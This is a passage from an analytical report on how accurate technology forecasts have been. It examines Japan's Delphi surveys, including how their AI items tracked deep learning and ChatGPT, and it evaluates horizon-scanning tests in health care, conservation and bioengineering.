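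A case from medicine is harder to classify. In 1992 the experts forecast that by 2020 doctors could transplant artificially prepared cells, not taken from fetuses, that would grow and take over the function of an organ. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells that could develop into any tissue, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells. Reviewers judged the forecast partly realized at the end of 2009. In 2014 surgeons in Kobe performed the first transplant of tissue made from such cells, into a patient's eye. The experts had described the medical use well and given a reasonable date for it, but they had not named the reprogramming of adult cells, which was the scientific surprise.

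In a 1991 report, Japan's Economic Planning Agency foresaw a market for personal mobile phones but underestimated its size. Washida and Yahata (2020) cite the forecast, which did not come from a Delphi survey, in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*. In its optimistic case, which assumed a breakthrough, the agency estimated that the market would be worth about $2 billion in 2000 and $5 billion in 2010. The market had reached about $10 billion by 1999, five times the estimate for 2000, and more than $20 billion by 2005, over four times the estimate for 2010.

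Washida and Yahata argue that the failure caused substantial losses, because many Japanese companies gave up their mobile phone business while the market was still growing. The forecast may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from those of foreign competition and the companies' own decisions. More usefully, they write that Delphi surveys have no means of measuring how widely a technology spreads. This is slightly too strong, since many items in the Japanese surveys ask experts when a technology will be in widespread use. But a date for widespread use does not show whether the market will be $2 billion or $10 billion, since "widespread" could describe both. To catch this kind of error, organisers would have to ask experts for quantities as well as dates.

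Some technologies were never listed in the surveys, and the clearest examples are those that the Korean committees found missing from both early surveys. Changing how organisers combine the answers cannot correct such an omission. It can only be caught when the panels write the items, or through the questionnaire if it invites respondents to add developments and someone reads what they write.

### The case for naming the function

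Yokoo defends the surveys by pointing out that they already included many of the concepts behind Internet services, though not the Internet itself. A government can often prepare for a function without knowing which technology will provide it. If people are going to buy goods from strangers over a network, the country will need rules on contracts, fraud and payment whether the network is ISDN or the Internet. Naming a technology too early can do harm, because it encourages a ministry to invest in something that may lose to a competing technology.

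Laws on cloning show that this kind of preparation is possible. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime to create a human embryo with the same genetic information as another person. The Act defined the offence by its result, so the law was in place more than five years before Dolly was born. Japan had listed the cloning of laboratory animals in its 1971 survey but did not pass a law against human cloning until 2000. The German example supports the argument for thinking about functions, but the Japanese one shows that someone also has to work out what would follow from a listed function and decide what to do.

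The defence is also weaker for developments that people have long wanted. Listing cheap energy, a cure for cancer or a library that people can search from home takes little foresight. Such an item can stay on the list for decades, and may eventually count as a success, without helping anyone decide when to act. The function of cloning had been on the list for 26 years, but an official who relied on the latest forecast date would have seen no reason to hurry.

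Not all the consequences follow from the function, either. Telephone companies would have run a worldwide ISDN network, and could have charged for each connection and controlled who offered services on it. On the Internet, anyone could set up a shop or send a million unwanted messages at almost no cost. A government that had prepared for electronic shopping in general would have been ready for some of this, but would have had little reason to expect spam or the rise of new companies that overtook the telephone companies.

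Organisers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by writing the main item about the function and then asking separately which technologies might provide it. In 1992 they could have asked when people in almost every country would be able to exchange data directly, and then asked respondents to rate ISDN and its rivals. A respondent who favoured a rival could have said so without having to reject the whole forecast.

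## Artificial intelligence in Japan's surveys, 1987 to 2025

Artificial intelligence has had two widely recognised breakthroughs since Japanese experts began writing Delphi items about it. In 2012 a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the boom in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Japan's panels wrote lists of items before and after both events, so it is possible to check whether the panels anticipated either one.

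For *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, NISTEP researchers Kishimoto and Tomizawa (岸本 and 富澤, 2025) searched the institute's database of past Delphi items for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. They found 122 items, none from before the fourth survey. The table shows their counts alongside the total number of items for seven of the nine surveys.

| Survey | Items that mention AI | All items | Share (%) |
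|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 13 | 1,071 | 1.2 |
| 1992 | 14 | 1,149 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 10 | – | – |
| 2001 | 5 | 1,065 | 0.5 |
| 2005 | 1 | – | – |
| 2010 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 2015 | 6 | 932 | 0.6 |
| 2019 | 29 | 702 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 44 | 836 | 5.3 |

The number of items mentioning AI fell to zero two years before the deep learning breakthrough. An official who used these lists in 2010 to see where change was coming would have had little reason to look at AI. The next list, finished in 2014, mentioned AI in only six items, although deep learning was already transforming image and speech recognition. By contrast, the number rose to 29 in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

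### Whether the panels followed fashion

The obvious explanation for the two peaks is that experts write about whatever is popular. 岸本 and 富澤 link the peaks to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010. *人工知能研究の新潮流 2025* (2025), a report from CRDS, the Japan Science and Technology Agency's research strategy centre, also describes AI as a field that has swung between enthusiasm and disappointment since the late 1950s.

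The early boom in AI items faded faster than the counts suggest, because panels carried old items over. By 岸本 and 富澤's groupings, the 43 mentions of AI from 1987 to 2005 cover only about 22 subjects. Thirteen of these first appeared in 1987, about six in 1992, two in 1997 and one in 2001. More than half of the AI items in 1992 were repeats, including one about imitating the brain's thought process. The only AI item in 2005, a chip that could understand emotions, had been on the list since 1997.

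But a keyword search measures vocabulary as well as interest. NISTEP's *ICT・アナリティクス分野の調査結果*, the information technology chapter of the 2015 survey, lists nine items under the heading "artificial intelligence", and only three contain the term. The others include a virtual actor that grasps what the director wants and a robot that learns adult skills from a human teacher. Another section, on vision and language, covers live speech translation, expressive synthetic voices and the recognition of objects in blurred video. One of its seven items contains the term.

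Adding the 12 items that the search missed in these two sections raises the 2015 total from six to 18, or 1.9 percent of the survey. Similarly, in NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), only one of the 11 items under "data science and AI" contains the term. Adding the other ten brings the 2019 total to 39, or 5.6 percent. Both totals are minimums, since other sections also had relevant items. On this count, the share roughly tripled between 2015 and 2019, compared with a more than sixfold increase when only keyword matches are counted.

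The zero for 2010 needs the same caution. After the boom of the 1980s, AI went through what the 2015 chapter calls its "winter", and researchers had good reason to describe their work as speech recognition or data mining. The search would return zero whether the panel ignored the subject or only avoided the word.

Other items in the 2019 survey support the fashion explanation better. At least five of the 107 information technology items mention blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, which had gone through a speculative boom in 2017. One describes ordinary people making 30 percent of their everyday payments in cryptocurrencies that no central bank controls, and another describes lifelong medical records built on blockchain. The experts expected both in Japan by 2033. If panels add items on whatever excites researchers, they will pick up some breakthroughs along with a number of fads.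 The increase in AI items looks like foresight now because AI succeeded, but an official in 2019 could not have used the item counts to tell breakthroughs from fads.

### Forecast dates and what AI can do in late 2026

The table lists the experts' forecast years for eight items on language, software and office work. The experts estimated when an item would become technically feasible anywhere in the world and when it would come into use in Japan.

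| Survey | Item | Technically possible | In use in Japan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Follow a conversation and join in naturally | 2025 | 2030 | AI assistants can do this in text and speech |
| 2015 | Interpret live in international business | 2025 | 2030 | Phones and earphones translate speech live, with some errors |
| 2015 | Verify large programs and fix minor bugs | 2024 | 2025 | AI agents fix bugs routinely; full verification is less common |
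| 2019 | Converse without seeming unnatural | 2028 | 2030 | Widely available since ChatGPT |
| 2019 | Generate convincing text, images and sound | 2027 | 2029 | In wide use |
| 2019 | Write, debug and test programs automatically | 2029 | 2032 | AI agents do all three |
| 2019 | Take over secretarial work, including reports, scheduling and budgets | 2027 | 2030 | Reports and scheduling largely possible; people still control budgets |
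| 2019 | Draft and amend the text of laws | 2028 | 2033 | Models can produce drafts, which officials must check |

The 2019 survey's dates for technical feasibility were too late for conversation, generated content and programming. 岸本 and 富澤 write that talking to ChatGPT felt natural, like talking to a person. If that is fair, the conversation item came true more than five years before the forecast date. Image generators that anyone could use also appeared in 2022. NISTEP counts a development as technically realized once researchers in a laboratory can see how to achieve it, so a reviewer might date both developments even earlier.

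The forecasts for secretarial work and drafting laws are harder to judge. A model that can write a competent report or a clause in a statute meets much of each item's technical requirement, but ministries have not handed their budgets or legislation over to software. The experts expected five years to pass between the development of a system that could draft laws and its use in Japan, one of the longest gaps in the field, and that caution may prove right.

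NISTEP opened the first round on 20 February 2019, six days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The earliest future period on the form was "2025 or before", so a median of 2028 means that at least half of the experts who dated the conversation item chose a later period. Many may not have heard of GPT-2, and those who had could reasonably have doubted that a larger version would hold a sensible conversation.

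The 2015 survey did better, although its experts had answered more than four years earlier. Its dates for conversation and interpreting were late by a few years at most, and its date for fixing bugs was about right. The earlier group probably did better by luck rather than through a better understanding of language technology. Both groups were forecasting roughly a decade ahead, which happened to be close to the truth for the earlier group. The year 2025 was 11 years away in September 2014, and 2028 was nine years away in early 2019.

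In the 2015 survey, the average forecast for about 95 percent of the information technology items was that they would be technically feasible by 2025. The organisers had written the list to cover developments up to 2050 and had not expected such early dates. They concluded that even experts could not judge this field with confidence more than 10 to 15 years ahead. In the 2019 survey, the most common forecast for 84 of the 107 items was between 2026 and 2030, so, as in the fifth survey, the dates gave little idea of which development would arrive first.

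The experts also rated how important each item was to Japan, and an official reading these ratings would have had little reason to put generative AI first. On a scale from −2 to +2, where +1 means "high", the item on generating text, images and sound scored 0.74, the third lowest of the 11 in its section. Extracting information from free text scored 1.28. The highest score in the field, 1.57, went to AI, sensors and robots that would relieve the shortage of farm workers, a sensible priority given Japan's ageing farmers. The survey listed generative AI more than three years before ChatGPT, but the experts thought it was eight years away.

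### Questions about expert-level AI

The organisers of the 2015 survey removed milestones such as AI surpassing human experts, which were the most relevant to a jump in AI, because they preferred developments that would affect daily life and the economy more directly. That is a reasonable way to choose items for a research budget, but it left later panels with no forecast of these milestones to update.

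In 2015, NISTEP asked respondents how uncertain and how discontinuous each development would be. They rated vision and language processing low on both. They rated the hardware section the most uncertain, largely because of items on a quantum computer, a chip that could process information like a human brain, and medical computers small enough to move through blood vessels. They rated supercomputing the most discontinuous.

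The expert who wrote up the vision and language results attributed the low ratings to steady progress built on collecting and analysing data, and thought that systems with a large social impact were only one step away. This explanation is partly right. Large language models did come from applying far more data and computing power to existing methods, so the experts roughly foresaw how the field would advance but underestimated how much it would achieve. Still, a ministry that used the discontinuity ratings to decide which technologies to monitor would have chosen hardware. The chapter's overviews of AI and of vision and language do not mention deep learning, although several respondents named it in their written comments.

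The panels for the 2025 survey reintroduced the question, with items on general-purpose AI that outperforms experts, AI that proposes experimental procedures, AI that forms hypotheses and tests them, and preparations for a "singularity" in which AI surpasses humans. 岸本 and 富澤 give importance scores for these items but no forecast years. General-purpose AI scored 79. Hypothesis-testing AI scored 72, near the bottom of the 44 AI items, half of which scored 80 or more. The two highest-scoring AI items, at 86, were comparing designs for infrastructure and using AI to create jobs and halve working hours.

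Some of these developments had arguably happened before the experts answered. In 2009 British researchers reported a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in its own laboratory. In December 2023 American chemists published a system, built on a language model, that planned and ran chemical reactions. As of late 2026, general-purpose models outperform specialists on many well-defined tasks in mathematics and programming. Whether the first item has come true depends on whether "experts" means experts in some fields or in all, and a future reviewer could easily rate it "partly realized".

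The forecast years for the 2025 items will be coarse in any case. The earliest future answer NISTEP offered was "2030 or before", so experts who expected a development within months had to give the same answer as those who expected it in six years. That range is longer than the time between the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which was less than four years.

### The delay built into the cycle

When ChatGPT appeared, the latest full survey, in which experts had forecast natural conversation for 2028, was more than three years old. NISTEP had asked experts to rate items again in a 2021 follow-up, but it did not open the next full survey until 20 June 2024. It published the results in May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The overall report, which also draws on the scanning and scenario work, followed in March 2026.

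Suppose that panels complete a new list every five years and that the results come out 11 months later, as in the latest round. A breakthrough would then appear in print after 11 months if it came just before the list was complete, and after almost six years if it came just after. If breakthroughs are equally likely at any point in the cycle, the average delay is about three years and five months. Publishing the results immediately would cut this by 11 months, while running the survey twice as often would cut it by 15.

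These figures assume that the panels recognise a breakthrough as soon as they next meet. The panels didn't fully do so after 2012, and AI became prominent in the survey only in 2019. The figures also measure only how late the survey is in recording a breakthrough that has already happened.

Because the survey cycle is slow, events can also overturn the experts' priorities between surveys. *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測* (小岩井, 2026) reports that NISTEP ran the 2021 follow-up because the COVID-19 pandemic began after the 2019 survey. The importance of a very light sensor for detecting infections, even on an aircraft, rose from 1.00 to 1.44, placing it sixth in the ranking. In the 2024 questionnaire of more than 4,700 experts, the five items rated most important concerned battery recycling, urban flooding, river embankments, protection against hacking and weather forecasting. Of these, only protection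 against hacking had been in the top ten in 2021.

The follow-up shows that NISTEP can repeat a survey early when circumstances change. Repeating a few dozen AI items would be cheap and would show how far experts had moved their forecast dates. However, organisers would normally repeat a survey only after a breakthrough had become obvious.

Smaller expert reports can appear much faster. CRDS published reports on AI research in June 2021, July 2023 and 2025. The 2023 report discussed the impact of generative AI less than eight months after ChatGPT's release and almost two years before the new Delphi results. These reports lack the thousands of expert opinions a Delphi survey collects, but a ministry that needs to understand a sudden change may prefer a good analysis that year to a broad survey two years later.

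### Whether horizon scanning changed the items

NISTEP made horizon scanning one of the four parts of both the 2019 survey and the latest one. The expert panels received the results as background information but still chose the items themselves. There is no good evidence that scanning changed their choices. AI items became much more common in 2019, when scanning was new, but the AI boom could explain the increase on its own. About three quarters of the 44 AI items in the latest survey were new, but ChatGPT is as good an explanation for that as scanning.

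The way panels edit their lists may limit what scanning can add. The experts who wrote the 2015 items on human–computer interaction started with the previous list. They deleted items that had come true, were too vague or seemed impossible, and added some based on recent research. A scan can suggest more additions, but a panel that rejects whatever seems impossible may also reject the early signs of a breakthrough, which are often hard to believe.

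NISTEP could measure the scan's effect by asking each panel to draft its list before seeing the scan, then publishing the draft beside the final version. Reviewers could see which items the scan had added. Some years later, they could check whether those items had proved more important than the rest.

In December 2020 NISTEP also began an annual survey of its expert network, partly to give the next panels more recent views. It asked 1,914 experts to describe technologies that had caught their attention, say whether each would arrive within ten years, and explain what breakthrough it still needed. Just over half responded, submitting 984 entries.

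In this format, NISTEP records each expert's suggestion separately instead of combining it with others in a median, which avoids one weakness of the Delphi survey. It warns that the Delphi method can bury minority opinions and make breakthroughs hard to catch. NISTEP's 2024 questionnaire included a comment box where respondents could propose other items. But someone still has to decide which suggestions deserve attention, and a correct early warning would be easy to overlook among 984 entries.

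## Accuracy tests of horizon scanning

Horizon scanning could catch developments that surveys miss, because a scanner can record one odd result without asking thousands of experts to agree on a date. The best tests of its accuracy are in health care, where agencies scan for new drugs and devices so that health services can decide in advance how to use and pay for them. British scanners flagged 71 percent of the technologies that later proved important, and Danish cancer specialists flagged 63 percent. But these results are based on only 15 important technologies in total, and the British scanners raised about six false alarms for every hit.

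### The British test

Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, at the University of Birmingham, warned the health service about new technologies. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) evaluated the centre's predictions as researchers would evaluate a medical test, by checking them against later evidence. They compared the impact the centre had predicted with experts' judgments, three to five years later, of what the impact had been.

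| Measure | What it gives | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of important technologies that the centre flagged | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | Share of unimportant technologies that it left unflagged | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged technologies that proved important | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged technologies that proved unimportant | 98% | 92–99% |

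These percentages and intervals imply a sample of roughly 120 technologies, only seven of them important. The centre flagged five of the seven, along with about 30 that proved unimportant. One more miss would have cut the sensitivity from 71 to 57 percent.

The negative predictive value is less impressive than it looks, because someone who dismissed every technology would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The centre's flags were still informative, since a flagged technology was more than twice as likely as the average one to prove important.

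Simpson and colleagues thought this accuracy acceptable, but cautioned that expert opinion is an imperfect measure of impact and that the centre's warnings may have changed the outcome. Early warning systems exist partly to control how quickly hospitals adopt new technologies. If a warning led hospitals to hold back, the technology would have had less impact, and the test would have counted a useful warning as a false alarm. All five authors worked at the university that housed the centre, so an outside team should repeat the test.

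### How false alarms multiply

About one in 17 of the technologies the British scanners chose from proved important. Important developments are probably much rarer in a broader search. The table applies the centre's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 candidates, first with 10 important developments among them and then with 100.

| | 10 of 1,000 important | 100 of 1,000 important |
|---|---|---|
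| Hits | 7 | 71 |
| Misses | 3 | 29 |
| False alarms | 267 | 243 |
| Correct silences | 723 | 657 |
| Share of flagged developments that prove important | 2.6% | 23% |

The scanners are equally good at telling important developments from unimportant ones in both columns. They wrongly flag 27 percent of the unimportant candidates, so when nearly all candidates are unimportant, false alarms far outnumber the important developments. If officials had time to examine only 20 of the 274 flagged developments in the first column and picked them at random, they would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one important one.

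Specificity would have to rise from 73 to 99.3 percent for half the flags in the first column to be right. Scanners usually try to raise the share of correct flags by screening the list again. A second group that was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently would keep five of the seven hits and 72 of the false alarms. After a third screening, about 23 developments would remain, fewer than four of them important. The list would be short enough to read, but it would have lost more than six of the original ten important developments. Real groups would probably do worse, because they read many of the same sources and tend to make the same mistakes.

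A long list of mostly false alarms may still be worth having if checking them is cheap. At €20,000 each, brief assessments of all 274 developments would cost about €5.5 million, or less than €0.8 million for each important one. That could be worth paying if early warning prevents a large loss. The list would be a poor basis for rewriting a law or building a factory, because each development on it is still very likely to be a false alarm.

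### Later tests in health care

The Danish test had no false alarms. Douw and Vondeling (2007), in *Selecting new health technologies for evaluation*, asked six oncologists in 2000 whether each of 19 new cancer drugs would affect Danish health care within five years. Their figures imply that eight drugs did. The oncologists had predicted an effect for five of these and for none of the other 11.

Douw and Vondeling conclude that specialists can predict which drugs are unlikely to have an impact, but should not be relied on to choose drugs for evaluation. The first conclusion is doubtful, because three of the 14 drugs that the specialists dismissed did have an impact. Their positive predictions were more dependable, since every drug they expected to have an impact did. Their specificity was therefore 100 percent, but this figure is uncertain because it is based on only 11 unimportant drugs.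 Its confidence interval extends down to 74 percent, about the level of the British centre.

Both tests started from technologies that somebody had already found. Eriksson, von Euler and colleagues (2018) chose a better starting point in *Did we see it Coming?*, their evaluation of Sweden's early warning system for medicines. According to the conference abstract *Evaluation of the Swedish Early Awareness and Alert System*, the test covered every new medicine that the European Medicines Agency processed between 2010 and 2015. The researchers checked whether the system had given each one priority before approval, then compared this with national sales in the second year after approval. Because the candidates came from the regulator, the score also accounted for any medicines the system had overlooked.

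*Barriers for Access to New Medicines*, a review of drug costs and budgets, describes the Swedish system's sensitivity as good, especially for cancer drugs and drugs that act on the immune system. Sales are also a less disputable measure of a drug's importance than expert opinion. But they measure spending, and many new cancer drugs are so expensive that scanners could expect large sales without knowing how much the drugs would help patients. A cheap drug that changed treatment might count as unimportant because its sales were low.

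Evaluations in Spain and Singapore used weaker standards. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, examined 338 non-drug technologies that the Spanish system had identified between 2016 and 2023. Of those found through its three main sources, 31 percent later received a full official assessment, and the system had identified all of them three years before they were assessed, which is useful notice. However, an assessment does not prove that a technology mattered, and being on the system's list may have helped it get one.

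*PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reported that scanners in Singapore identified 1,703 medical technologies in four years and assessed 20 in depth. Fourteen of the 20 belonged to fields that a Canadian agency had listed as leading trends. This overlap measures agreement between two agencies, which may have read the same journals and overlooked the same things. A better test would follow the other 1,683 technologies and see which became important.

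Health scanners also have an advantage over people looking for scientific breakthroughs, because a new drug must pass through years of trials and its maker has reason to tell the health service that it is coming. Even so, the dates companies give are unreliable. Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, checked what companies had told the British centre about 123 drugs that European regulators later approved. Only 44 percent of the predicted application dates and 24 percent of the predicted approval dates were right to within a month. A month is a strict test, but the companies were predicting dates for their own products in late trials, and the sample left out drugs that failed.

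Longer-range health forecasts have had less scrutiny. *Past speculations of future health technologies* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2017) collected 685 technologies from 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010, and said that the studies' accuracy still needed research. The median horizon was ten years, so at least half of the dated forecasts were due by 2020, and reviewers could now score them.

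### Conservation and bioengineering

Conservation scientists set themselves a harder task by looking for issues that few people in their field know about. They carried out their first global scan in 2009 and chose 15 topics. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) used scientific papers and news coverage to judge what had become of the topics. Five appeared to have had widespread effects and attention, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged.

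Microplastic pollution was the scan's best warning. British researchers had described tiny plastic fragments in the sea in 2004, but most governments still had no policy on them in 2009. The United States banned plastic microbeads in wash-off cosmetics in 2015. An environment ministry that took the scan seriously would have had several years to study the problem before the public demanded action.

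Synthetic meat, another of the five successes, is less convincing. By 2019 it had attracted investors and much press coverage, but no company was yet selling meat grown from animal cells, so it still had almost no effect on land or wildlife. The reviewers were judging effects but also attention, which is easier for a topic to attract. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* goes further than the reviewers did, calling all five topics major global issues.

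Eleven of the 15 topics had at least moderate effects. This is a high share, but it is hard to know how much of it reflects skill. Sutherland led both the original scan and the review, so the review was not independent. Interest in the environment also grew over the decade, so many topics the scanners did not choose may have grown too. The review cannot measure the scan's sensitivity, because it started from the scan's list of topics.

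Reviewers could test a horizon scan by using its records to follow the rejected issues as well as the chosen ones, and seeing whether the chosen ones became more important. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe how these scans usually work. About 25 experts each submit two to five issues anonymously, for a total of 50 to 125. Everyone scores them for a mix of novelty, plausibility and possible impact. Participants then investigate the highest-scoring issues, preferably ones outside their own specialty, discuss them at a workshop and score them again. The top 15 are published.

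A 2017 scan of biological engineering used the same method to cut 70 issues to 20. The scanners expected five issues to have an impact within five years, and the National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) gives some early results. One of the five was human genome editing, and the first babies with edited genes were born in 2018. Another was new forms of gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population, and these soon won support from large research funders.

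Neither example shows that the scanners found something obscure. Chinese researchers had already caused a worldwide controversy in 2015 by editing human embryos. Gene drives attracted funding, but nobody had released one in the wild by 2022, the end of the five-year period. The National Academies chose a few examples to illustrate the scan and did not score all 20 issues. A full review is now possible for the five short-term issues, and will be possible in 2027 for the ten that the scanners expected to matter within five to ten years.

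Experts who advised the National Academies objected to using a hit rate for such scans, because a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. They suggested judging a scan by whether it had led policymakers to consider more issues or options. This would capture a real benefit, but it wouldn't measure accuracy, because a scan full of false alarms would also lead policymakers to consider more issues.

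### A comparison with conventional scenarios

Washida and Yahata were troubled by failures such as Japan's 1991 mobile phone forecast and compared scanning with other methods. In May 2019 they showed 262 Japanese adults 20 scenarios written between 2006 and 2014. They asked whether each scenario was accurate and whether society had changed significantly in the area it covered. The table gives the average share of respondents who agreed or somewhat agreed.

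| Scenarios | Method | Number | Accurate (%) | Significant change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2006 | Scanning | 8 | 40.3 | 49.0 |
| Business students, 2012 | Scanning | 6 | 42.7 | 43.9 |
| NEDO, a state technology agency, 2007 | Roadmap | 3 | 24.0 | 38.4 |
| Deloitte, a consultancy, 2014 | Conventional forecasting | 3 | 30.8 | 41.0 |

Nine of the 14 scanning scenarios scored higher than every conventional one, but four scored lower than all but one of the conventional scenarios. These four included an Asian economic community with talks on a common currency and a world in which factories make everything to order.

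The respondents judged the scenarios by their impressions of society, which can be wrong. The scenario with the highest accuracy score, at 58 percent, described a wave of sophisticated crime and a decline in public security. Online crime was a growing problem, but total recorded crime in Japan had fallen every year since 2002 and was at its lowest since the war. Half the respondents agreed with a scenario in which the Japanese no longer thought of themselves as middle class, although about nine in ten people still called themselves middle class in the government's annual survey. Washida and Yahata chose ordinary people because they cared about how far a change had spread through society, but statistics would often have measured that better.

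The two sets of scenarios also had different subjects. Most of the scanning scenarios described social trends such as ageing, inequality and labour shortages, many of them already under way. The roadmap scenarios described cities full of police robots and skyscrapers more than a kilometre high. NEDO had drawn them up mainly to present technologies that might be developed, not to predict what society would be like. Scanning scenarios about skyscrapers might have been just as inaccurate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the subject.

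The researchers' choices add to the doubt. They rejected four of NEDO's five pamphlets, mostly because they looked too futuristic, and used three of the five scenarios in the fifth. This may have helped the conventional side by removing its wildest ideas. But the comparison was also uneven because the NEDO scenarios were meant for about 2025, while the 2006 scanning scenarios were meant for 2019, the year of the survey, although six more years would not have produced the skyscrapers. Washida and Yahata also say only that Deloitte "seems to have" used a conventional method.

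Washida had a stake in the result. He had published the 2006 scenarios with colleagues, and the students attended his business school. He and Yahata disclosed where the scenarios came from, but someone with no connection to either method should have selected them.

Finally, the survey did not cover what the scenarios had left out. The first iPhone appeared the year after the 2006 scan, and by 2019 most Japanese adults had a smartphone. None of the eight scenarios from 2006 describes such a device, although in one, people feel a need to disconnect from the network. A set of scenarios could therefore score highly while missing the industry whose growth the government had underestimated in 1991.

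### Where warnings get lost

A warning can fail because nobody collected the signal, because scanners collected it but ranked it low, or because they reported it and nobody acted. Each failure needs a different remedy, and most of the tests measure only how well scanners ranked the signals.

The failure to collect a signal is the hardest to detect. The British and Danish tests and the reviews in conservation and Spain could not reveal a technology missing from the list they started with. The Swedish design can, because the regulator supplies the list, but no regulator keeps a list of coming scientific breakthroughs. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, add that some future developments leave no evidence in the present. They propose writing a wide range of scenarios, working out what early signs each would produce, and searching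 for those signs. This gives scanners a reason to look in unfamiliar places, but it cannot help with a development that nobody imagines.

Collecting more signals also makes ranking harder. If scanners doubled their pool from 1,000 candidates to 2,000, and the second thousand contained only two important developments, they would gain one or two hits and about 270 false alarms at the British centre's accuracy.

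Ranking discards some useful warnings. The British centre failed to flag two important technologies even though it had predictions for them, and the Danish specialists considered and dismissed three important drugs. Rowe and colleagues warn that scanners tend to keep information that fits their beliefs and discard the rest. The scoring rules can have a similar effect. Conservation scanners look for plausible issues, which sensibly excludes nonsense, but a discontinuity may look implausible until shortly before it happens. An issue that three experts rate very highly and 22 consider absurd would probably not reach the final 15.

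An easy remedy would be to publish the rejected candidates. Wintle and colleagues report that organisers of an international scan of Antarctic research put all of the roughly 1,000 questions they received in a public database, along with the 80 they chose. These were research questions, not forecasts, but a technology scan could do the same. Reviewers could then see which rejected signals had become important, and whether a few scanners had recognised their importance at the time.

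Scanners can also report a warning that nobody uses. Rowe and colleagues note that scanners tend to hold junior positions and may not know what worries senior managers. Wintle and colleagues think the risk is greater when researchers produce a scan that no government asked for, because it may be unclear who should respond. Health scanning has less of this problem because agencies already have procedures for assessing flagged drugs and devices.

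This failure is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. According to Washida and Yahata, one of them presented eight weak signals to a workshop in Tokyo in November 2014. Three concerned infectious diseases, including tuberculosis and syphilis, one concerned prostitution and drug use in EU countries, and four concerned China. Few people showed any interest. Washida and Yahata argue that the signals clearly foresaw the COVID-19 pandemic, but none concerned a new respiratory virus, and the speaker treated disease and China as separate subjects. Ebola was also spreading in West Africa at the time, so concern about epidemics was not unusual. His listeners could not have used the signals to prepare specifically for COVID-19, but could have supported better preparation for epidemics in general.

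### Whether automation improves detection

The OECD guide *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. It describes using AI to analyse material as a methodological advance, but warns that early signals are hard to interpret. The key technologies it identifies include quantum technologies, advanced materials and bioengineering, all of which governments were already funding.

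The OECD also calls for robust standards. In health care, *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points to a lack of standard guidance on reporting how scanners identify, select and rank technologies. If a study omits these details, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether scanners never found a missed technology or found it and rejected it.

Software can probably help with collection, since it can search far more material than people can. Wintle and colleagues are too optimistic in expecting AI to allow searches free of the human searcher's biases, because AI systems learn from text that people wrote and may favour subjects that people already discuss. Software also misses whatever is not online or is behind a paywall. A scientist at a conference may hear about an unpublished result months before any program could find it.

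The evidence on ranking is indirect. Rowe and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that statistical algorithms are much better than people at finding weak but valid clues in large amounts of information. But such algorithms work best when they can learn from many past cases with known outcomes, and there are few well-documented breakthroughs.

In one example from disease surveillance, software found a signal but underrated it. HealthMap, a system in Boston that searches online reports for outbreaks, sent an alert about pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, but rated its seriousness at three out of five. ProMED, a similar service with human editors, published a fuller warning the same night. The software found the outbreak quickly, but people still had to recognise its importance. Doctors had also already noticed the outbreak, which made it easier to detect than a technology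 that does not yet work.

None of the tests described above compared people with software on the same candidates. A fair trial would give both the same documents and shortlist length, then have independent judges assess all the candidates, including the rejected ones, some years later. Testing a current language model on documents from 2009 would not be fair, because its training data would also cover what happened next. It might choose microplastics, for example, because its training data included the later bans. Organisers would need to use a model trained only on material from before the test date, or record a current model's choices now and wait to assess them.

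## Comparisons of forecasting methods in archives of past forecasts

National reviews and tests of horizon scanning mostly score one method at a time. Several researchers have collected old forecasts made by different methods and scored them together. The success rates they report range from 14 percent to about 80 percent, but much of that range comes from differences in the scoring rules and the choice of forecasts.

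### Forecasts that had to name the year

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested how nine features of a forecast, including its method and time horizon, were related to its accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time horizon, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39 percent of these forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14 percent did when they looked 11 years or more ahead.

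The drop is striking because the rule allows long-range forecasts a wider margin of error. A five-year forecast counts as correct within a three-year window, and a 20-year forecast within a 12-year window. If errors grew only in proportion to the horizon, the success rate would stay level.

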